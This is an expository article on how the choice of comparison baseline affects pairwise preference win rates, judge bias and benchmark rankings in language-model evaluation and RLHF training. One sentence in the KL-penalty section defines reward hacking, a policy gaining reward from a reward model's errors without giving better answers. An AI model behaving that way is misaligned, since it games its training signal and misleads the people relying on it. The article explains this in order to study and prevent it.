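# What a policy's outputs are compared against: the choice of baseline in pairwise preference evaluation and training

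## Pairwise preference models and the second answer they need

Pairwise preference evaluation measures the quality of a language model's output by comparing it with another response to the same prompt and judging which is better. Developers use it where no program can check an answer, as with summaries, advice or fiction, and they use the same kind of comparison to train models. They can choose the other response, called the *comparison baseline*, from several sources, including a person, an earlier version of the model, a competitor's model, or a second attempt by the same model. This choice affects the result of the evaluation and can also affect the behaviour that a model learns from such comparisons.

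### Policies, preference models and win rates

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and each run draws one of them. Researchers call this distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability of answer y given prompt x. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the policy in statistical terms, with the prompt as a covariate and the answer as a structured output drawn from a conditional distribution.

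A *preference model* takes a prompt and two answers and gives the probability that the first answer is better. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as P(y ≻ y′ | x) and interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. They require it to be antisymmetric, P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x), so swapping the two answers turns 70% into 30%. Developers can train such a model on human choices, or they can give a general-purpose language model the question and both answers and ask which it prefers. A language model used this way is called a *judge*. A judge's verdict is often coarser than a probability. For example, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, use a five-point scale from a clear loss (−2) through a tie (0) to a clear win (2).

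The *win rate* turns verdicts into one number. A win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0, and the win rate is the average over prompts. With probabilities in place of verdicts, the win rate of policy π against baseline π′ is

P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts x, answers y from π and answers y′ from π′.

Comparing against a single human-written answer per prompt is the special case in which π′ puts all its probability on that answer. The formula has no term for the quality of π alone.

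The average also hides the share of ties. A win rate of 60% over a hundred prompts may mean 60 wins and 40 losses, or 20 wins and 80 ties, with each tie counted as half a win. If the judge has to pick a side every time, its choices cannot reveal the share of ties, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge*.

### Position bias and the swap

Real judges are not antisymmetric. They show *position bias*, meaning that their verdicts tend to depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of nearly equal quality, then showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Those judges are long out of date, but newer ones also show the bias. *Are We on the Right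 Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs and found that swapping the answers failed to reverse the verdict in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. All three are small or cheap models, so a stronger judge would probably do better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is most pronounced when the two answers are close in quality. Verdicts therefore depend more on order when the baseline is closer in quality to the policy.

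The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues declare a win only if the same answer is preferred both times, and a tie otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same rule and puts the bias at up to 10 to 15 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues show why swapping the order of the two answers works. Their argument uses log-odds, defined as log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Suppose the difference in quality adds q to the log-odds that the judge prefers an answer, and standing first adds b. The log-odds are then q + b when the answer stands first and q − b when it stands second. Averaging the two removes the bias and leaves q, but q and b can't be separated using only one order. If q = 1 and b = 0.8, the judge prefers the answer with probability 86% when it stands first and 55% when it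 stands second, and the average log-odds correspond to 73%.

Most judges return only a letter rather than a probability, so in practice evaluators average verdicts, and the cancellation is then only approximate. The mean of 86% and 55% is about 70%, a little short of 73%. For two equally good answers, the mean is exactly 50%, whatever the bias. Swapping therefore removes the advantage of being shown first but pulls the win rate slightly towards 50%. For a judge that must pick a side, scoring disagreements between the two orders as ties gives the same expected win rate as showing each pair once in random order, with less noise. Swapping does not correct a judge's preference for longer answers, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

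### The Bradley-Terry model

Much of the theory rests on one assumption about where preferences come from. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a score r(x, y) and makes the probability of preference depend only on the difference:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the *score gap*. A gap of 0 gives a win rate of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Equal steps in score change the win rate less and less as the gap widens, until the win rate hardly moves (saturation).

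A pairwise preference model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. A 73% win rate on a prompt means that the policy's answer scores one unit above the baseline's, but both answers may be very bad.

The model also implies that score gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Human preferences need not follow this rule. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts instead from the log-odds of preference for each pair of answers, which can take any value, and treats Bradley-Terry as the special case in which the log-odds are a difference of two scores. That special case cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and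 C over A.

### Models that score one answer and models that need two

A *scalar reward model* reads a prompt and one answer and returns a score. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that yields a single number, and fit it to human comparisons so that preferred answers score higher. After training, the model can score an answer without a second answer to compare it with. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) contrasts this pointwise form with a pairwise variant that takes both candidates as input. A model that reads both answers together need not obey Bradley-Terry, but it always needs a second answer to produce a result.

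The scalar model still depends partly on a baseline, because its zero point is set by convention, often as the average score of some reference answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, normalised their reward model so that answers from the starting model, where preference training begins, had an average score of 0. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set zero at the average score of human-written summaries. Munos and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model implicitly compares answers with those in its training data, so its scores change with the data, whereas a pairwise model is essentially free of this dependence. Their argument applies when preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model, but if preferences fit that model exactly, enough comparisons from any source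 that covers the relevant answers will recover the same differences between scores.

Absolute grading would remove the need for a second answer, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number. Zheng and colleagues warn that model judges may also miss subtle differences when grading answers singly, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. In their data, though, GPT-4's single grades agreed with human votes about as well as its comparisons did, so the case for pairs rests more on sensitivity and stability than on overall accuracy.

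### Where the second answer comes from

Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day with a girl he met at a festival. He has had a girlfriend for three years, but "no actual dating happened", and he is nervous and excited. The task is to summarise the post in a sentence or two. The summary from the policy under test, which Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human feedback, begins: "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach." The rest is a request for tips and a mention of his nerves. The table lists answers this summary could be compared against. The last two might have come from a rival model or a second sample from the policy.

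| Source of the second answer | Summary of the post |
|---|---|
| Human exemplar (by the author of the post) | "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." Then asks what to bring and do. |
| Starting model (fine-tuned on human summaries) | "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago", at the beach. Then asks what to bring and do. |
| Another model | Beach date tomorrow with someone from a festival. What should I plan? |
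| Current policy, second draw | First date tomorrow, a bike ride to the beach. Nervous! What should I bring? |

The policy's summary is the same in every comparison, but how it differs from the other summary depends on the baseline. The human exemplar muddles the three years and overstates the fear. The starting model's summary omits that this is a first date. The second draw is about as good as the policy's summary, so the order of presentation may well determine which is preferred.

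Each source also suits a different question. Comparison with a human exemplar tests whether the policy writes better than the people who supplied the text, while comparison with the starting model tests whether training improved anything. Another model can serve as a common baseline, chiefly because comparing every pair of models takes many more comparisons. For 22 models and 750 prompts, Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 173,250 comparisons per judge to cover all pairs, against 16,500 with one fixed baseline. Sometimes one model is a natural choice, as when a new training method closely resembles an existing one.

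When the baseline is the current policy itself, the win rate is 50% however good the policy is, because pairwise preferences are antisymmetric. This win rate therefore cannot measure progress. Comparing two responses sampled from the policy can still show which is better, and training can use that.

Finally, the second answer may come from a pool. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, each model is compared with many others. Munos and colleagues similarly train a policy against answers from either a blend of the starting model and the current policy or a running average of past policies.

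Early work on learning from human feedback compared outputs with both human text and the language model that training started from. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had labellers compare their trained summarisers with the starting model and with human reference summaries. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons among summaries from the current policy, the starting model, human references and other baselines.

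### Other things called "baseline" and "reference"

The same literature uses these two words for three things that are not comparison baselines. One is the reference policy in the *KL penalty*, a training cost that grows as the policy departs from a fixed model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both train on the modified reward

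R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the reference policy, normally the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has come to give an answer 20 times the probability that π₀ gives it, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 of its reward. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, and so limits its scope for *reward hacking*, that is, for gaining reward from the reward model's errors without giving better answers. But π₀ writes nothing here. It only assigns a probability to the policy's own answer, and no judge compares two texts.

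These two roles are easy to confuse because one model often both supplies the opposing answers and serves as the reference for the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues describe a training objective that rewards the policy for answers preferred to those of π₀ and subtracts a KL penalty for diverging from π₀. A developer could change the model used for either role without changing the other.

A comparison baseline is a text that the preference model needs to compute a reward, whereas a baseline in policy-gradient training is a number subtracted from the reward. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of an answer in proportion to its reward. Raw rewards make the updates noisy, so the algorithm first subtracts an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt. This estimate can come from a *value function*, a model trained to predict it, or from the mean reward of a group of answers to the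 same prompt. With the group mean, rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the answer leaves the expected update unchanged and, if the estimate is good, reduces its variance. (A group mean that includes the answer's own reward shrinks the expected update by a fixed factor but keeps its direction.) Changing the text used as a comparison baseline, however, can change which answers earn the most reward.

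A correct answer included in the judge's prompt to help it grade can also be mistaken for a baseline. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, and in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first. When they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then put that solution into the judge's prompt, the failures fell to 3. The solution served as an answer key, while the judge still compared the two models' answers. A human-written text can be used either as a key or as one of the two answers compared, so a paper that mentions "reference answers" may mean either, and often readers can tell which only from the wording of the judge's prompt.

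## How a win rate depends on the baseline

A win rate describes a pair of policies, so it can change when only the baseline changes. An evaluator can sometimes convert a win rate against one baseline into a win rate against another, but the conversion assumes that every answer has a single score, all prompts are alike and the judge is consistent. If any of these assumptions fails, the choice of baseline can affect the size of a measured improvement, and often the order of two policies.

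### One improvement against three baselines

As an illustrative calculation, suppose that training raises a policy's score from 0 to 1 on every prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these win rates:

| Baseline's score | Win rate before training | Win rate after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 points |

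The policy improves by the same amount in every row, but its win rate rises about eight times as much against the baseline at 0 as against the baseline at −3. The top and bottom rows show *saturation*, where the baseline nearly always loses or nearly always wins, so real changes in quality barely affect the win rate.

Win rates saturate gradually. The slope of the logistic curve at a win rate of p is p(1 − p), so a small rise in score of δ adds about 0.25δ to a win rate of 50%, 0.09δ to one of 90% and 0.01δ to one of 99%. The slope is the same at 5% as at 95%, but the gains in the table differ because the improving policy moves closer to the strong baseline and further from the weak one. If training continues, a baseline that is too strong becomes more useful for a while, and one that is too weak becomes less and less useful.

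Both kinds of saturation occur in practice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, used as the baseline, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts could not separate the other models. *Language Model Council* (2024) reports that an uncompetitive baseline separated the best models poorly in a trial run on 5% of its data.

If every prompt is alike, converting a win rate to log-odds recovers the score gap under Bradley-Terry. A rise from 4.7% to 11.9% becomes a rise from −3 to −2, and a rise from 95.3% to 98.2% becomes a rise from 3 to 4, so the improvement is 1 in both cases. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses this conversion to predict the win rate of one pair of models in a group of three from the win rates of the other two pairs.

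Estimating a gap this way is unreliable when the win rate is near 0% or 100%, because the estimate depends on few verdicts. Over 500 prompts, a win rate of 98.2% means nine losses. Chance could easily have made it six or twelve, which would put the estimated gap at 4.4 or 3.7. At 50%, an equally likely swing in the count would move the estimate by only about 0.1.

### When prompts differ

Models have different strengths on different prompts. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to predict a separate Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models on each prompt. On 41,507 held-out votes, using one score per model predicted the results better than a coin flip, and using a separate score for each prompt added an improvement several times as large. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*,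 Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that some of these strengths last. After allowing for each developer's overall rating, Anthropic's best models did persistently worse than expected on English prompts and Cohere's did better in creative writing, but most such differences fluctuated around zero.

Such differences can reverse a ranking even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly on every prompt. In the following invented example, half the prompts ask for code and half for creative writing. The first baseline scores 0 on both, and the second scores 3 on coding and 0 on writing.

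| | Coding score | Writing score | Win rate against (0, 0) | Win rate against (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 0 | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| Policy B | 1 | 1.2 | 75.0% | 44.4% |

B has the higher win rate against the first baseline, and A has the higher win rate against the second. Compared directly, A beats B on 88.1% of the coding prompts and 23.1% of the writing prompts, or 55.6% overall. A gets exactly 50% against the second baseline because their scores are the same, but the reversal does not depend on this. If the baseline's writing score is held at 0, A has the higher win rate once the baseline's coding score passes about 0.3. At a coding score of 1, the win rates against the baseline are 69.0% for A and 63.4% for B.

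This happens because the curve is steepest near a 50% win rate, so a given difference in quality changes the win rate most when the contest is close. A is 2 units better than B at coding, and B is 1.2 units better than A at writing. Against the baseline at (0, 0), A wins 95.3% of coding prompts and B wins 73.1%, so A's 2 units give it a lead of only 22.2 percentage points. B's 1.2 units give it a lead of 26.9 points in writing, where A wins 50%. Against a baseline that is strong at coding, the coding contests are closer and A's lead there grows to 38.1 points, while B's lead in writing is still 26.9.

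Averaging win probabilities therefore gives the most weight to prompts on which the policy and the baseline are close. Even when an evaluator counts every prompt equally, the choice of baseline implicitly weights them. For policy A against the baseline at (0, 0), the slope of the curve is 0.25 on writing and 0.045 on coding, so a small improvement in writing raises the win rate between five and six times as much as an equal improvement in coding.

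This weighting also affects what developers gain from their work. In the leaderboard model of Raman and colleagues, the value of improving in a category is the category's official weight times the average slope of the curve at the developer's gaps to its rivals. Evaluators set the official weights, but the slopes depend on how strong the rivals are. If improving takes equal effort in every category, developers gain most where they are about level with their rivals.

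#### Why one score per model is not enough

Fitting a single score to each model does not remove the problem. Raman and colleagues point out that an average of logistic functions is generally not itself a logistic function, so single scores may not be able to reproduce the average win rates. In the coding and writing example, A and B have win rates of 72.6% and 75.0% against the baseline at (0, 0), which correspond to log-odds of 0.98 and 1.10. The difference implies that A will win 47% of direct comparisons with B, but A wins 55.6%. Frick and colleagues address this by fitting a new Bradley-Terry model to whichever set of prompts interests the user. That gives the best single scores for those prompts, but it can't make the single-score assumption true.

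Differences between prompts also complicate the evidence on inconsistent judges. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude-3-Opus. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo will win 68% against Claude-3-Opus, but it won 72%. Xu and colleagues treat the discrepancy as a mild violation of transitivity, but a consistent judge could produce the same three numbers. Suppose that on half the prompts GPT-4-Turbo scores 1 above GPT-4o, which scores 0.1 below Claude-3-Opus. On the other half, GPT-4-Turbo scores 1 below GPT-4o, which scores 2 above Claude-3-Opus. Applying Bradley-Terry to each prompt and averaging gives win rates of 50%, 68% and 72%. These scores are invented and don't explain the observed result, but they show that such a discrepancy in average win rates is weak evidence that a judge is inconsistent.

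This can happen even on a single prompt, since a policy's answers to it can vary in quality. Munos and colleagues construct an example with a poor answer scoring 0, a middling one scoring 0.69 and an excellent one scoring 2.20. An erratic policy gives the poor answer two thirds of the time and the excellent one otherwise, while a steady policy always gives the middling answer. The erratic policy has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the steady one wins 50/99 of their direct comparisons. Which policy has the higher win rate also depends on the baseline. The steady policy leads by 66.7% to 63.3% against a baseline that always gives the poor answer, but the erratic policy leads by 23.3% to 18.2% against one that always gives the excellent answer. Log-odds therefore recover the score gap exactly only if the gap is the same in every comparison.

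#### Averaging log-odds instead

Converting each comparison to log-odds before averaging can stop the baseline from affecting the order of the policies. Under Bradley-Terry, the result is the policy's average score minus the baseline's average, which is the same for every policy tested. In the coding and writing example, A's average score is 1.5 and B's is 1.1, so A leads by 0.4 against any baseline.

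This method needs a probability for each comparison, because a bare win or loss has infinite log-odds. It also weights lopsided comparisons heavily. Raising the probability of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Few users would notice the first change. To estimate how often people will prefer the new policy to the one they already use, an evaluator should average probabilities, with the existing policy as the baseline.

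Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show that choosing a baseline is unavoidable. They require an evaluation to give a higher value to an answer that is more likely to be preferred, and to weight prompts, policy answers and baseline answers by how often each occurs. They prove that the only such evaluations are win rates against a chosen baseline distribution, though the preference probabilities may first be passed through an increasing function such as the log odds. Different functions stretch different parts of the probability scale, and preference data alone do not determine which to use.

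Under Bradley-Terry, if one policy's answers score at least as high as another's on every prompt, its win rate is at least as high against every baseline. Zhang and Ranganath prove the corresponding result for the best possible policy, which always gives the highest-scoring answer and so does best against any baseline. Changing the baseline can therefore reverse the ranking of two policies only if each does better on some prompts, as A and B do. This is often true of models from different developers and of training runs that trade one ability for another.

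### When answers have no single score

Preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) are called *intransitive*. No scores can represent them, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

A circle can arise even if every person has a consistent order of preference. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers to one prompt. Call the answers brief, detailed and friendly. One person ranks them friendly, brief, detailed. Another ranks them detailed, friendly, brief, and the last person ranks them brief, detailed, friendly. Two people out of three then prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to friendly, and two prefer friendly to brief. The win rates depend entirely on which answer serves as the baseline:

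| Baseline | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Detailed | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Friendly | 33% | 67% | 50% |

Each answer comes first against one baseline and last against another. If the answers had scores that determined their win rates, the highest-scoring one would come first against every baseline. Averaging log-odds no longer helps, because the log-odds are not differences between scores. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives every answer the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Training a policy against one fixed answer from the circle teaches it to produce whichever answer beats that one.

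Rankings can also depend on the baseline when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose the brief answer beats the detailed one 55% of the time and the baseline 60% of the time, while the detailed answer beats the baseline 70% of the time. The direct comparisons put brief first, detailed second and the baseline last, but the win rates against the baseline put detailed ahead of brief. Under Bradley-Terry, those two win rates would imply that detailed beats brief 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call circles *hard* non-transitivity and departures from the Bradley-Terry prediction *soft* non-transitivity. They found both in language-model judges on single prompts, where differences between prompts can't be the cause.

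A cycle in which each policy beats the next is weaker evidence of intransitive preferences than a cycle among individual answers. Munos and colleagues show why with nine answers numbered from 1 to 9, where people always prefer the higher number. Policy A draws evenly from answers 2, 4 and 9, policy B from 1, 6 and 8, and policy C from 3, 5 and 7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. The preferences between answers are transitive, and the cycle comes from averaging over them. To find out whether a judge's preferences are cyclic, researchers have to compare individual answers to the same prompt.

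### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can also distort preferences that do fit Bradley-Terry. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the effect:

observed win rate = true win rate × sensitivity + (1 − true win rate) × (1 − specificity).

Sensitivity is the probability that the judge picks the policy's answer when people prefer it, and specificity is the probability that the judge picks the baseline's answer when people prefer that one. If both are 90%, the observed win rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × the true win rate, so it always lies between 10% and 90%.

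With such a judge, the estimated improvement depends on the baseline even if all prompts are alike. When the policy's score rises from 0 to 1, its observed win rate against the baseline at 0 rises from 50% to 68.5%, and the change in log-odds gives an estimated improvement of 0.78. The estimate is only 0.42 against the baseline at 3 and 0.21 against the one at −3, because the same errors distort the log-odds more when the true win rate is close to 0% or 100%.

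If the error rates are known, evaluators can reverse the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Here they would subtract 0.1 from the observed win rate and divide the result by 0.8. An error rate that is below 50% and the same for every comparison does not change the ranking of policies.

Real judges err more on some kinds of questions than on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped 0% to 4% of the time on individual knowledge questions and 28% to 46% of the time on individual coding questions. Some flipping is expected when two answers are equally good, so these are not error rates.

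A judge whose error rate differs between types of prompt can reverse a ranking even if the baseline stays the same. Suppose that in the coding and writing example the judge is always right about code but reverses 30% of its verdicts on writing. Policy A's win rate against the baseline at (0, 0) stays at 72.6%, because its writing is level with the baseline's and the errors cancel. Policy B's win rate on writing falls from 76.9% to 60.7%, so its overall win rate falls from 75.0% to 66.9%, below A's.

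## Which baseline lets a benchmark tell models apart

A leaderboard has to rank many models, and comparing every pair soon becomes expensive. M models make M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the work. If each model is compared only with one fixed baseline, doubling the number of models only doubles the work, and a new model needs one round of comparisons instead of one for every model already listed. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) puts the cost of evaluating one model at $10 on AlpacaEval and $25 on Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks that work this way. Using a single baseline loses some accuracy, and how much depends heavily on which model serves as the baseline.

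### The baselines of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval consists of 805 fairly simple instructions. Its first baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. According to PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons with that model, losing about 38 of 805, which left later models little room to do better. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Xu and colleagues list an early GPT-4 at 22.1% against the new baseline.

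Arena-Hard began in 2024 with 500 difficult prompts, most of them technical. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, chose GPT-4-0314 as a strong baseline, but newer models soon overtook it. OpenAI's o1-mini averages 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the results for 72 models on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. The second version of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, a third of them for creative writing. Its baseline appears to be o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit NeMo Skills uses o3-mini in its settings for this version, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists o3-mini at exactly 50, the score a model gets against itself.

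Evaluators can still use the older baselines. The documentation of EvalScope, another toolkit, lists GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline for AlpacaEval and GPT-4-0314 as the baseline for the first Arena-Hard. Today's best models would probably beat either baseline on nearly every prompt, so these versions can no longer separate them well. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard has not changed since December 2024.

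AlpacaEval also uses its baseline to correct for length. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a regression estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Among the 20 models for which Xu and colleagues give figures, this correction raises Claude 3 Opus from 29.1% to 40.5% and lowers Yi-34B-Chat from 29.7% to 27.2%, which moves Yi-34B-Chat from seventh place to fourteenth. The correction depends on how much a model's answers differ in length from the baseline's, so a baseline with shorter answers would change it.

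Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to PyPI. LMSYS gives 0.91 for the same length-controlled benchmark, and Xu and colleagues give 0.95. Each source calculated its figure from a different set of models, so comparing correlations across sources doesn't reliably show which benchmark is better.

### Twenty-two baselines on the same prompts

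To measure the effect of the baseline, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five open-weight judges compare 22 models' answers pairwise on the 750 prompts of the second version of Arena-Hard, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. Each judge's comparisons gave 22 rankings, one with each model as the baseline. The researchers compared each ranking with the same judge's all-pairs ranking, in which a Bradley-Terry model combines all 231 pairings, and with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena.

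Their measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked open model from Google. The ranking based on it had a τ of .957 against the all-pairs ranking, with 5 of the 231 model pairs reversed. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a τ of .818 and 21 pairs reversed.

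The other judges gave the same verdict on o3. The table shows the best τ that any baseline reached with each judge, next to the τ for o3:

| Judge | All-pairs ranking: best baseline | All-pairs ranking: o3 | Human ranking: best baseline | Human ranking: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | .957 | .818 | .581 | .324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .948 | .662 | .590 | .305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .957 | .766 | .495 | .200 |
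| Qwen3 235B | .965 | .801 | .505 | .295 |
| Qwen3 8B | .965 | .818 | .419 | .257 |

No baseline did worse than o3 with any judge, on either standard. The paper's text gives the largest drop as .19 for the all-pairs ranking and .30 for the human one, but the full tables, which are the source of the figures here, give .286 (with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge) and .295 (with GPT-OSS 20B).

τ is high when the baseline ranks in the middle and low when it ranks near the top or bottom, forming an inverted U. The evidence for this drop is firmer for strong baselines than for weak ones. Llama 4 Maverick, which DeepSeek-V3 ranks as weak, gave a τ of only .827 with DeepSeek-V3 as judge but .922 with GPT-OSS 120B. The judges rank the models differently, so Maverick may not be near the bottom of GPT-OSS 120B's ranking.

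A smaller test on AlpacaEval, with 11 models, showed more clearly that weak baselines do worse. Falcon 40B, an old open model, had a τ of .600, while Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B reached .964. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently the baseline that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses, came second to last with .782. Arena-Hard apparently uses o3-mini, which looks like a better choice because it reached .948 with DeepSeek-V3.

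### Why a very strong or weak baseline wastes prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt *informative* for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. If both models clearly lose to the baseline, the prompt doesn't help rank them. If the judge records only wins and losses, and a share w of the models beats the baseline on a prompt, that prompt separates about 2w(1 − w) of the model pairs. This is 50% if half the models win but only 18% if one in ten does.

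Averaged over all prompts and pairs, the share of informative prompts was highest with o3-mini as the baseline, at 61%, compared with 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 45% for o3. The share can exceed 50% because the judges' five-point scale also separates slight wins from clear ones. Baselines with more informative prompts tended to give rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and the share of informative prompts accounted for 59% of the variation in τ. However, a high share doesn't prove that the judging is good, because a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would make half of all prompts informative.

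If the Bradley-Terry model holds and verdicts are independent, this share is the only thing about a comparison of two models that the baseline changes. Let A, B and the baseline have scores a, b and c on a prompt. The chance that A wins and B loses, divided by the chance that B wins and A loses, is

e^(a − c) / e^(b − c) = e^(a − b).

The baseline's score cancels, so if all prompts are alike, the choice of baseline affects how many prompts are informative but not A's edge over B on those prompts.

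### How many prompts a benchmark needs

Evaluators can therefore work out how many informative prompts they need and divide by the share that the baseline provides. Don-Yehiya and colleagues do this for a sign test, which ignores prompts where the two models get the same verdict and asks whether A did better than B on more than half of the rest. If A's true share of the informative prompts is p, the number needed is about

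n = [(0.5 × 1.645 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% risk of declaring A better when the two are equal and an 80% chance of detecting A's lead if it exists.

| A's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
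| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Halving A's lead roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are plenty to detect a 60% share but too few for a 55% share, even with the most informative baseline. By the same formula, the smallest share they can detect is about 56.7% with o3 as the baseline and 55.8% with o3-mini.

A test that uses the margins of victory as well as wins and losses needs fewer prompts than the sign test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a simulation in which 54% of prompts were informative, the average over the 22 baselines. They found that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test needed 930 prompts to detect the smallest lead, while the sign test would need 1,143.

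Benchmarks of this size can still separate models that differ widely in quality. LMSYS reports that the first Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 models with 95% confidence, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. But those 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to GPT-3.5 Turbo and below, so many of the pairs were easy to separate. It is harder for developers to choose between two good versions of a model.

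Using more prompts did not make o3 a good baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues raised the number from 50 to 750, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The average baseline's agreement with the human ranking rose until, at about 600 prompts, it roughly matched the all-pairs ranking's agreement. Agreement for o3 stayed far below that. If wasted prompts were the only problem, o3 should have caught up too, but more slowly. Differences between prompts may explain the rest, because with a very strong baseline the ranking depends mostly on the few prompts on which other models can compete with it.

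### When the judge itself is wrong

High agreement with an all-pairs ranking shows that a baseline can reproduce the judge's ranking with fewer comparisons, but not that the ranking is correct. The same judge decides every comparison in both rankings, so if it favours long answers, both will rank wordy models too high, and τ may still be close to 1.

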